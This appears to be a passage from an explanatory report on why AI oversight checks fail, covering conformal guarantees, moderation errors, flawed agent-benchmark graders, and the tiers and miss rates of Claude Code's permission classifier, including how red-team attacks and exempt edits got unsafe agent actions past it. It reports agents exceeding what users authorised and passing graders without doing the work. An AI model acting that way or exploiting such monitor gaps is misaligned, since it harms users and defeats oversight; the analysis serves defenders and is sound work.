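Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can turn almost any model's scores into a rule with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose an operator has a random collection of 999 bad file edits, and a judge has given each one a suspicion score. The operator takes the 50th-lowest score as a threshold and sends every future edit with that score or a higher one to a careful human reviewer. A new bad edit escapes only if its score is among the 50 lowest of the 1,000. If it comes from the same mix of work as the others, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so its chance of escaping is at most 50 in 1,000. Formally:

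P(escape | bad) ≤ α, with α = 5%

This limit holds however poor the judge is, because a poor judge sends more good edits to people. But it applies only to the average. A rule that let through 80% of bad settings edits and 3% of other bad edits would still meet it, because the overall rate is 4.5%.

The operator can extend the guarantee to settings edits by naming them as a group in advance and calculating a separate threshold from bad settings edits alone:

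P(escape | bad, g) ≤ α for every named group g

With α at 5%, each group needs at least 19 bad examples. With fewer, the only safe threshold sends the whole group to a person. The 999 bad edits would include about 20 settings edits, which is barely enough. Both guarantees assume that the labels are right and that future edits resemble past ones, so they can fail if a subgroup grows.

Ideally, the same limit would hold for every single case x:

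P(escape | bad, X = x) ≤ α for every x

Statisticians call this conditional coverage, and no method can usefully provide it without further assumptions when cases are so varied that they never repeat exactly. If an edit looks harmless but the operator's records contain nothing identical to it, the operator cannot rule out that edits exactly like it are always bad. A rule that works whatever the truth is must therefore send the edit to a person with a probability of at least 1 − α. The same argument applies to every other edit, so people would have to read at least 95% of the work, and the operator would gain almost nothing from having a judge.

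Multicalibration asks for less than this, but it can cover a great many overlapping groups at once. It concerns judges that estimate the probability that an output is bad. Such a judge is calibrated if, among the outputs to which it assigns a risk of 10%, about 10% are bad. Suppose it assigns 10% to 1,000 edits, and 100 of them are indeed bad. If the 1,000 include 20 settings edits and 16 of those are bad, the judge is calibrated overall but badly wrong about settings. A multicalibrated judge has to be approximately right within every group on a chosen list:

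|E[Y − v | p(X) = v, X ∈ G]| ≤ ε for every group G on the list and every risk estimate v

Here p(X) is the judge's estimate for output X, Y is 1 if the output is bad and 0 if it is good, E is the average, and ε is the permitted error. In practice the requirement excludes combinations of group and estimate that are too small to measure. A developer can meet the requirement by repeatedly finding a group and a risk level where the estimates are off by more than ε and shifting them by the average error. Each correction reduces the judge's mean squared error by at least ε² times the share of outputs it affects, so the process must eventually stop.

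The list can be very long, because it can include every group that a simple rule can pick out from recorded features. But somebody still has to record the right features. The health survey in the earlier office example would get no protection unless the system recorded how many people worked in each department. An accurate estimate of risk is also not enough to catch a bad edit, because a judge could satisfy the definition by giving every settings edit the average risk for settings edits, without being able to tell a good one from a bad one.

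Guarantees for groups that nobody has named are possible under stronger assumptions. Sohoni and colleagues prove one that holds if the features the classifier uses are available and each subgroup forms its own bell-shaped cluster in them. With n training examples, the loss on the worst subgroup then comes within roughly 1/√n of the best achievable, much as it would if the subgroup labels were known. They acknowledge that estimating the data this accurately is hard to ensure in practice. On the photographs of blond and non-blond people, their method raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 40.3% to 53.7% when it had to guess the subgroups from the classifier's own features, compared with 89.3% when training used the true subgroup labels.

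## Content moderation: posts that match a rule but not its purpose

Some of the groups that broad categories hide in content moderation are well known because their members have complained for years. They include patients who share pictures of symptoms and people who quote an insult to condemn it. Platforms sort and judge posts much as overseers sort and judge AI work, although people write most of the posts. Some of the platforms' mistakes are on public record in unusual detail.

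### From a purpose to a nudity detector

Meta says it restricts adult nudity because some users are sensitive to it and because some intimate pictures show minors or people who never agreed to their publication. A photograph rarely shows whether its subject consented, so the standard's rule is based on what is visible. For example, it bans uncovered female nipples, with exceptions for purposes such as health education. Meta enforces the rule with a classifier trained to find nudity in photos.

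In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram with eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms and short descriptions in Portuguese. Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. A classifier detected nudity, and the system removed the post without human review. The case reached the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Instagram's moderation decisions and can overrule them. The Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* explains that the software failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image. Instagram's nudity standard made an exception for breast cancer awareness, so the post had broken no rule. The company learned of the mistake only through the Board. It restored the post in December, after the October awareness campaign had ended.

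Under the written standard, the removal was judge error, because the standard covered the post and the classifier misapplied it. But the classifier tested only whether the picture contained nudity, and it got that right. By that test, the post was an atypical task, and a more accurate nudity detector would have removed it with more confidence. The Oversight Board makes a similar point when it calls the policies behind fully automatic removals "essentially embedded into code".

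According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, Instagram improved its detection of text about breast cancer in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the system would previously have removed. That figure doesn't measure how many of those posts the reviewers left up.

### One wrong entry in a matching bank

Classifiers can assess images that nobody has seen before, but Meta also uses matching banks for images that people have already judged. When a reviewer selects an image for a bank, the system converts it into a hash, a string of data that works like a fingerprint. Each bank belongs to a policy or part of one. The system compares new uploads and older posts with the bank and applies a preset action to every match. It may delete the post, add a warning screen or, if the bank holds permitted images, leave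 the post alone. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) pointed out in a comment to the Board that such a bank appears to find duplicates of known images, not new examples of forbidden content.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a post that was removed because of one wrong entry in an image bank. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with the words "Baton and Kick". A reviewer mistakenly added the image to a bank meant for criminal organisations, although Meta required two reviewers to agree before adding an image. In January 2022, the system matched the post to the bank and took it down. By then the post had three views and no user had reported it.

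The system removed other copies as well. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 (98%). The user in the Board's case lost because Meta upheld the removal under a different policy, on violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that this decision was also wrong. A successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank. The number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the image was still in the bank about a month later, when the Board raised the case.

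A bank doesn't necessarily cause more mistakes than separate reviews. Suppose reviewers misjudge a certain kind of image 2% of the time, and users have posted 1,000 copies of one such image. If reviewers judged each copy separately, they would wrongly remove about 20. If they judge the image once and the bank applies the result to every copy, there is a 98% chance of no wrong removals and a 2% chance of 1,000. The average is the same, but the bank's mistakes all come from one decision, which makes them easier to notice and quicker to correct if someone acts on the alert.

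A bank of permitted images can multiply an error in the same way. If a reviewer added a harmful image to it by mistake, every copy would stay up, and no surge in appeals would trigger an alert.

### Posts that share words with hate

These two cases show how such errors arise but not how common they are. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) set out to measure them for hate speech. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people who worked on online hate at non-governmental organisations, one of whom described systems that flag people for quoting abuse to call it out. From this they built 29 narrow tests. Eighteen use hateful posts, and the other 11 use harmless posts that share words or structure with hateful ones. The harmless posts include negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die"), counter-speech, which answers hate and often quotes it, and reclaimed slurs, which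 members of the insulted group use among themselves. Templates repeat many of the sentences for seven protected groups, and the full set has 3,728 short cases.

The table shows some of the results for two commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, which the researchers tested in December 2020 and January 2021.

| Test | Correct answer | Cases | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
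| Direct threats | Hateful | 133 | 100% | 4.5% |
| Negated hate | Harmless | 133 | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 173 | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | Harmless | 141 | 18.4% | 79.4% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 81 | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| All 29 tests | | 3,728 | 76.6% | 33.2% |

Without the four harmless tests in the table, which make up 14% of the cases, Perspective's overall score would have been about 87%. Perspective had apparently learned that certain words and phrases signal hate, and gave too little weight to their context. SiftNinja did much better on negated hate and counter-speech, but mainly because it approved nearly everything, including 91% of the hateful cases. An operator who counted only wrongful removals would have chosen SiftNinja.

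When Willats, Pennington and colleagues repeated the HateCheck test in *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), the hate categories in OpenAI's moderation service now caught every hateful case and flagged only 23 of the 1,165 harmless ones. Even if all 23 were counter-speech, they would be only 7% of the counter-speech cases. Perspective flagged 21% of the harmless cases, down from 52%, but missed 19% of the hateful ones, up from about 10%.

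Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three small open models on HateCheck in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*. The best of the three, Llama-3-8B, still misclassified 94% of the sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it. Telling another model, Mistral, that some offensive posts are not hateful reduced its errors on harmless cases that look hateful from 35% to 23%, but it then made more errors on disguised hate.

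High scores on HateCheck are also weaker evidence than they used to be, because anyone training a model can download the test. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 had seen it in training, since the model did best on it when the prompt included no definition of hate speech. Willats and colleagues tested how well good results carry over to new groups by putting Trump voters, furries (people who identify with humanlike animal characters) and homeless people into the templates. Accuracy fell from 99% to 89% for OpenAI's hate categories and from 86% to 43% for the hate category in Meta's LlamaGuard 3. Some of the drop reflects differences in policy, because a platform may reasonably decide that hate speech rules don't protect voters. But an operator who did want to protect these groups could not have predicted the drop from the original score.

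The researchers' employer, Contextual AI, sells a system that looks up a written policy before each decision. After the researchers added the new groups to its policy, the system scored 96% on them. But when they removed furries from the protected list, its detection of hate against Trump voters fell from 94% to 86%, although they had not changed the part about Trump voters.

### When the post doesn't contain the answer

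Reclaimed slurs are harder to moderate than counter-speech, because the words alone often don't show whether a use is reclaimed. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 real posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities targeted by the slurs had labelled about 59% of the uses as reclaimed. The systems' agreement with the labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on a slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where nearly every score was negative. One system, WildGuard, flagged all of the reclaimed uses. Its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not to judge posts, but a platform could easily use it for posts too.

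Some of the models in this audit are old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, but a newer model would have the same difficulty with posts that don't show who wrote them. The community members assumed that the author belonged to the group when they labelled each use, and a platform often can't know that.

Adding an exception to the rule improved one system's score without making it better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. The system, Google's ShieldGemma, takes its policy from the prompt. When Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language was not a violation, ShieldGemma's estimate that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The score improved because the system had been too strict and the exception made it more lenient in general.

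### Harmful posts that look permitted

A rule that flags offensive words misses hate speech that avoids them. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries. On a set of long online comments with openly hateful language, Amazon's service missed 8% of the hateful examples and Perspective missed 21%. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set in which the hate is implicit, Amazon's service missed 52% and Perspective missed 75%. One ToxiGen example is the claim of a "direct correlation" between the melanin in people's skin and their worth. It contains no slur or threat and reads like a research finding, which platforms normally allow.

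The same services could be far too strict with other posts. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen examples about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. Moving the threshold would not fix both problems, because a stricter one would catch more implicit hate but also flag more harmless posts that mention these groups.

Newer models also often miss implicit harm. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four models to judge posts by one criterion at a time: offensive wording, whether the author meant harm, or whether the post contained usable instructions. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught 92% of the posts that the original annotators had marked as harmful. When judging only the author's intention, GPT-5.2 caught 33% of the posts that violated this criterion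 and Gemini caught 25%. Their accuracy on it was still above 90%, because few posts violated it. When judging offensive wording, the models often flagged joking, mild or quoted language that the criterion explicitly allowed.

The labels in this test are approximate. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each post on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. In a check of 200 posts, the majority vote of five human annotators matched 84% of the intention labels. When violations are rare, a modest number of wrong labels could account for many of the apparent misses.

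A second result is more relevant to pipelines that use different criteria for different categories. Someone who asks how to kill a person and get away with it expresses a harmful intention but provides no instructions. Llama 3.1 judged this message unsafe under both the criterion for intention and the criterion for instructions. On real chatbot conversations where the two criteria called for opposite verdicts, GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right 17% of the time and Gemini 7%. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The models seem to judge how harmful a message is overall, whichever criterion they are given. If a judge does this, sending a task to the category with the right criteria helps very little.

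### What the recorded reason hides

Outsiders checking such decisions usually have only the reason the platform recorded. In the Colombian case, Meta gave two different reasons for removing the same cartoon, and both were wrong. A table of removals by policy would have counted the post as support for a criminal organisation, with no sign that it was a satirical drawing of the police.

Software can record reasons that are just as uninformative. LlamaGuard 3 has 14 hazard categories, but in the audit of slurs it filed nearly everything it flagged under "hate", whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory. Sorting its decisions by reason would not separate the mistakes from the correct ones. WildGuard gives no category.

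The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to submit a statement of reasons to a public database for each removal or restriction. The original list of grounds included "scope of platform service", a catch-all that could cover almost anything a platform chose not to host. The statements do not include the posts themselves, so a researcher can count the decisions under that heading but cannot tell whether they were right or what kinds of post they concerned. The database also omits harmful posts that the platform left up.

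Meta audited matching banks one at a time and had no accuracy figure for each policy. It also barred the Board from publishing how many posts the wrong bank entry had removed, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its systems. Readers of the decision therefore can't tell what share of the affected users appealed, only that 98% of the appeals succeeded.

### Uniform rules or judgement in context

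The best argument for uniform, automatic enforcement is speed. The Oversight Board accepts this argument for child abuse images and for intimate images shared without consent, where even a short delay can cause irreparable harm. A matching bank suits confirmed child abuse images particularly well, because a copy is harmful whoever posts it and whatever the caption says. For images of nudity or a police emblem, the caption can change whether the post should be removed.

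Uniform rules also let people know in advance what they may post. The Board requires rules to be clear and publicly accessible, and it criticised the company because Instagram's short guidelines appeared to ban a picture that Facebook's longer standard allowed. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which consistent enforcement increased users' trust, and note that many users believe platforms are inconsistent. Judging each post in context can make inconsistency worse. In Zhang and colleagues' check, pairs of human annotators agreed only 71% of the time on whether an author meant harm.

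Few users would want the kind of consistency that treats unlike posts alike. In a case about protests in Colombia, the Oversight Board overturned the removal of a post in which demonstrators used a slur. They had used it once, in a chant that mainly criticised the president, at an important political moment and in a country with few other outlets for political expression. A classifier that looks for slurs takes none of this into account. People who expect such a classifier may also change how they write. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) notes that Meta advises users on how to word counter-speech so that its systems don't mistake it for hate.

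One compromise is to apply a uniform rule first and send posts that might be exceptions to human reviewers, as Instagram now does with breast cancer posts. This works only for exceptions that someone has already noticed, and tests tend to include mainly the clearer ones. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a later version in ten languages, dropped reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. Both omissions make sense for a test that needs clear answers, but a system can pass without being tested on the posts where context matters most.

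### Who appeals an approval?

Some of this evidence applies directly to AI oversight. Developers built LlamaGuard and WildGuard to check conversations with chatbots, and OpenAI's moderation service filters hate speech for ChatGPT. The wider pattern probably applies too, because a judge of AI work can also respond to an output's surface features and miss its purpose. But the error rates do not transfer, so HateCheck results are little help in estimating how often a model would approve a faulty file edit.

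Appeals are the biggest difference. Someone whose post is removed usually notices, knows what the post meant and wants it back. Through appeals, the platform can learn about its mistakes from the people best placed to recognise them, without having to search for them. The information is incomplete, since many users don't appeal and those who do are more likely than others to have a good case. Even so, 215 appeals were enough to trigger an alert about one image in Meta's banks.

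AI oversight gets similar information when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, but someone who receives wrongly approved work usually has no reason to object. Platforms have the same problem with harmful posts they leave up, but other users can see and report them, whereas an internal file may have no readers outside the office.

Sometimes a person harmed by the mistake will eventually report it. In the earlier office example, the cleaning company would ask why its payment had not arrived, and the office would trace the wrong account number. But the employee whose health answers went to every head of department might never find out.

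## Agents: one test for many tasks, one permission rule for many actions

The people who receive an agent's work may never learn that a check wrongly approved it, so someone has to test the checks. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for agent benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with automatic graders. Benchmarks are meant to measure what agents can do, not to oversee them, but their graders resemble the routine queue in the office example because one kind of check decides whether finished work passes, often over hundreds of tasks. Permission systems decide which of an agent's actions need checking while it is still working, so a gap in their rules can let the agent do damage before anyone grades the result.

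### One kind of check per benchmark

In SWE-bench, agents try to fix reported bugs in real software. SWE-bench grades the fixes with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. In OSWorld, agents operate a desktop computer, and the grader checks the state they leave it in. GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, compares the agent's final answer with a stored one.

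*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-part checklist for benchmarks like these and applies it to ten popular ones. The first part requires that an agent can solve the tasks only if it has the ability the benchmark claims to measure, and seven of the ten benchmarks had flawed tasks. The second requires that the grader pass the work if the agent has done the task and fail it otherwise, and seven had flawed outcome checks. The third covers how openly the developers report weaknesses, and all ten fell short.

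Some of the resulting errors reached 100% in relative terms, so an agent's entire score could be unearned. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could get full marks without completing any jobs. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Errors also lowered scores. Changes to live websites had broken the checks for 13 of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks, and one leading agent's score on that part of the benchmark was 28 points too low.

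A SWE-bench task about the charting library seaborn shows how a reasonable test can pass bad work. The library's curve-fitting function failed when the data had missing values. The test blanks out the same five rows in both columns of a table. One agent's repair passed, but it removes the blanks from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length, so it fails on a table with a single blank cell. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that wrong repairs could pass on about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version people had checked by hand. This made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

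OSWorld's grader checks only the parts of the computer that the task is supposed to change, so an agent could complete the task, delete an unrelated folder and still pass. For oversight, this gap may matter more than inflated scores. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, has the same weakness.

### The airline agent that does nothing

In tau-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. It talks to a customer, follows a written policy and can change a database of bookings or orders. Afterwards, the grader compares the whole database with the correct version, so it would detect unrelated damage that OSWorld's grader would miss. For some tasks, the grader also checks the agent's replies for required text.

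Suppose a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the policy forbids a refund and decline. The database should end up unchanged, so if the task has no required text, an agent that returns an empty reply also passes.

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Leaving the database alone is therefore enough to pass 38% of the airline tasks. This flaw can add at most 38 points to an agent's airline score, and real agents usually gain less. Suppose there are 100 airline tasks, 38 of them of this kind, and an agent handles 31 of the other 62 properly. On the 38, it declines correctly 20 times, gives the customer wrong information but changes nothing 12 times, and makes a forbidden change 6 times. The 12 tasks with wrong information still count as passes, so the agent scores 63%, which is 12 points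 higher than the 51% it handled properly.

The grader does catch the six forbidden changes. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the 38% scored by the agent that did nothing, so it must have made forbidden changes in some of the tasks that the do-nothing agent passed, and it rightly failed those. Comparing databases works for a task that requires a booking, but only partly for one that requires a refusal, because the comparison cannot distinguish a considered refusal from no work at all. The refusals are atypical tasks in the sense used earlier. An office would have the same problem if it asked an agent to delete duplicate invoices and checked only whether every remaining invoice was unique. If there were no duplicates to begin with, an agent that never opened the file would pass.

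### Repairs and newer audits

Zhu and colleagues document repairs to an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites. One of its checks accepted indirect evidence that an attack had worked, which overstated performance by 32.5 points. Another was set up incorrectly, and fixing it lowered agents' success rates by 10 points. Correcting both reduced the overestimate by 33 points. Such repairs affect future scores, but published scores stay wrong until someone reruns the agents or regrades their saved work.

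Audits of newer agents and benchmarks have also found many doubtful passes. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tested five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and another five on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through typed commands. They put four questions to each recorded pass:

- Does the benchmark's own grader pass the saved work when it runs again?
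- Can the answer be traced to something the agent computed or read?
- Is the agent's final report free of serious false claims?
- Do five runs of the same task all end in the same result, whether pass, partial credit or fail?

Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam (22.6%) and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench (42.2%) met all four conditions. The graders were not necessarily wrong about the rest. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 passes failed the last condition, which an agent can fail even after correctly solving the task once. The first condition comes closest to measuring wrong verdicts. On Agents' Last Exam, 34 of the 84 passes failed it, as did 24 of the 180 on Terminal-Bench, although some failed only because the grader could not run offline.

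Broad categories cannot explain all of this, because Agents' Last Exam has a separate grading script for every task. The scripts were also consistent. When Sediqin and colleagues ran each one five times on the same output, the verdict never changed on any of the 108 tasks. A specific and consistent check can still pass work that it shouldn't. It may also test the wrong thing. A check on the end state alone cannot detect when an agent reached the right end state while breaking the rules on how to get there. Sediqin and colleagues cite an audit by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that this had happened in 27% to 78% of reported successes.

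*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) suggests one reason such faults can go unnoticed. Caban examined four widely used agent benchmarks and found that three score everything by a single fixed rule. When two people or models judge the same work, their disagreements at least show where to look for faults, but a single rule produces no disagreements. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, of which 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion in the whole field could be quite different.

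### Which actions get a check

A grader can wait until the work is finished. A permission system has to decide before each action, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session. Claude Code's auto mode therefore sorts actions first and checks only some of them. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, there are three tiers:

1. Actions that only read, such as opening or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has approved in advance with a rule.
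2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the computer and work that the agent hands to other agents.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the results of earlier actions, which might contain planted instructions. Its default criteria include more than 20 blocking rules, such as rules against sending internal data outside the company or switching off logging. A quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same information and can reverse the decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session,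 the system escalates to a person.

Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees. The first stage flagged about 850 of them (8.5%). The second cleared about 810 of those, which spared users needless blocks and left about 40 actions blocked (0.4% of the total). But on the 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the second stage cleared some actions it should have blocked, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both.

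The 0.4% estimate is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% estimate is less precise because it comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Narrowing that range to three points either way would take about 600 cases, and Anthropic can collect them only when an agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and somebody records it.

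Even the wide interval assumes a random sample of overeager actions, but the 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which probably makes the classifier look somewhat better on them than it would on new ones. A larger test gave a more precise miss rate of 5.7%, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, but it used 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data rather than real overeager actions.

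### Actions the classifier never sees

All these rates describe actions that reach the classifier. Anthropic says that most actions are allowed before that point. If an action in an exempt tier is dangerous, nothing blocks it, so its miss rate is 100%. The miss rate of the whole system is then:

total miss rate = e + (1 − e) × m

Here e is the share of dangerous actions that fall in exempt tiers, and m is the classifier's own miss rate. With m at 17%, the total share of dangerous actions missed is 17% if none are exempt, about 25% if one in ten is, and about 42% if three in ten are. Improving the classifier lowers m but cannot bring the total below e.

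Edits are exempt because editing files is most of what a coding agent does, and checking each edit would slow down routine work. Anthropic also argues that people can review edits inside the project through version control, which records every change to tracked files and can restore earlier versions. That is a good argument for ordinary source code, provided someone reviews the change before it does any harm. It is weaker for files that control a live system, such as the deployment settings in the earlier example, because a bad edit may take effect before anyone reviews it.

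In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many of an agent's actions fell into the exempt tier in a deliberately hard test. They gave Claude Code 128 requests, often vaguely worded, to tidy up or restart parts of a simulated software operation. Each request came with an exact list of what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something.

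| Actions | Total | Unsafe | Unsafe and allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt edits | 93 | 51 | 51 (100%) |
| Checked by the classifier | 160 | 91 | 64 (70.3%) |
| All | 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) |

The exempt edits made up 36.8% of all actions and 35.9% of the unsafe ones, so e in the formula is 35.9%. Even a perfect classifier would have left more than a third of the unsafe actions unblocked. But the classifier caused more of the misses than the exemption did. If it had also checked the edits and missed 70.3% of the unsafe edits, the share of all unsafe actions missed would have fallen only from 81% to 70%.

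These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, as Ji and colleagues stress. They wrote the requests to test the limits of what the user had authorised, and they used one model in simulated environments. Of the 51 unsafe edits, 49 came from one of the four kinds of task, so a different mix could have produced a much lower share. Another model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. The test does show that consequential actions can end up in the exempt tier without anyone trying to put them there. An operator would need to know how often this happens in everyday work, which neither Anthropic's 17% nor the 36.8% measures.

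Other systems use similar exemptions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because some files there could change the agents' own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a workflow to run, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) examines a deployed system where some checks never fired and others never ran. Even good records of what went wrong can't show how accurate a check is if it never runs.

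Users also create their own exemptions. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules covered almost any command. Auto mode suspends the very broad rules, but narrower ones still take effect before the classifier checks the command. Anthropic acknowledges in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can let a destructive command through. An optional setting sends nearly every shell command to the classifier but adds some delay.

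Anthropic has since narrowed the exemption for edits. According to its *Permission modes* documentation as of November 2026, edits to certain protected files go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project. This moves some of the riskier edits into the checked tier, but only those Anthropic identified in advance.

### Compared with a person clicking "approve"

For many users, the alternative to auto mode is approving actions by hand. In the trial described earlier, auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the paid testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Both missed 110. Having the testers review the commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

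The trial used clearly dangerous commands. It didn't test edits in the exempt tier or compare auto mode with an attentive expert. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Manual approval is in practice another coarse category, because the user gets the same kind of prompt for a harmless command as for a disastrous one. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, but they reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be right, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a different approach.

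In May and June 2026, Anthropic also compared the two modes in real work by having a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Because the model graded whole sessions, these figures could include harm from exempt edits, which the trial with testers left out. This comparison is limited because nobody assigned users to a mode at random, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

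The classifier's own miss rate depends heavily on the test:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions, March 2026 (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks, March 2026 (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Unsafe actions after often vague requests, April 2026 (Ji and colleagues) | 91 | 70.3% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August 2026 (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |

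Anthropic changed the classifier during these months, but the March and April results are only weeks apart, so most of the gap between 17% and 70% probably comes from the choice of cases. "Dangerous actions" is itself a broad category that includes very different kinds of action, and whoever assembles the test decides how much each kind counts.

### Where the code is going

After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by trying to get harmful actions past it, Anthropic split up some categories that had been too coarse. Its changes mainly gave the classifier more information about the context of an action. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Apollo designed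 the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

One of the additions concerns pushes, which send code from a developer's computer to a repository, often one that a team shares. The same command can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the repository is private or public. A permission system that treats all pushes alike will either let some leaks through or obstruct one of the most common steps in programming. The classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push goes ahead.

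The criteria then depend on both the destination and the content. Under the November rules, code that belongs to a repository can normally go there. Confidential material from elsewhere can go to a private repository but not to a public one. Anthropic does not treat a private destination as sufficient permission to send passwords, access keys or personal data.

The revision also loosened one rule. In March, the default criteria blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch, the version everyone else builds on. By November, they allowed these pushes unless the content broke another rule. The criteria now depend less on which branch receives the code than on who can read it and what it contains. The classifier judges pushes to branches with names such as "production" separately, because those pushes may put the code into use immediately.

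If the classifier cannot tell whether a repository is public, it assumes the repository is private unless the name, the address or something earlier in the conversation suggests otherwise. It then judges the content by its other rules. Doubtful cases therefore get the more lenient treatment, whereas ChatGPT gives users of uncertain age the stricter under-18 version. A strict default would stop more leaks, but it would also interrupt developers whenever the system failed to recognise a private repository. Anthropic's published figures don't show how much of the overall fall from 12% to 7% is due to the destination check.

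Similarly, Claude Code now also checks for unsaved changes before running a command that could discard them, and tells the classifier what it finds. The command is harmless in a folder without unsaved changes, but in another it could destroy a day's work.

Both checks give the classifier information about what an action would affect. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) distinguishes this from information about what the user has permitted. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 overeager actions were mistakes about permission, so knowing more about the destination would probably not have prevented them. More information can also hurt performance, as it did on the overeager cases when Anthropic showed the classifier the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions.

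## When the mix of tasks changes

The measured miss rate of Claude Code's classifier depended heavily on which dangerous actions a test contained. The tasks a deployed pipeline receives also change over time, so a miss rate measured in March may be wrong by June even if nobody has modified the router, the criteria or the judge. A difference between the tasks a pipeline was built and tested on and the tasks it now receives is called a distribution shift.

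### Same category, different work

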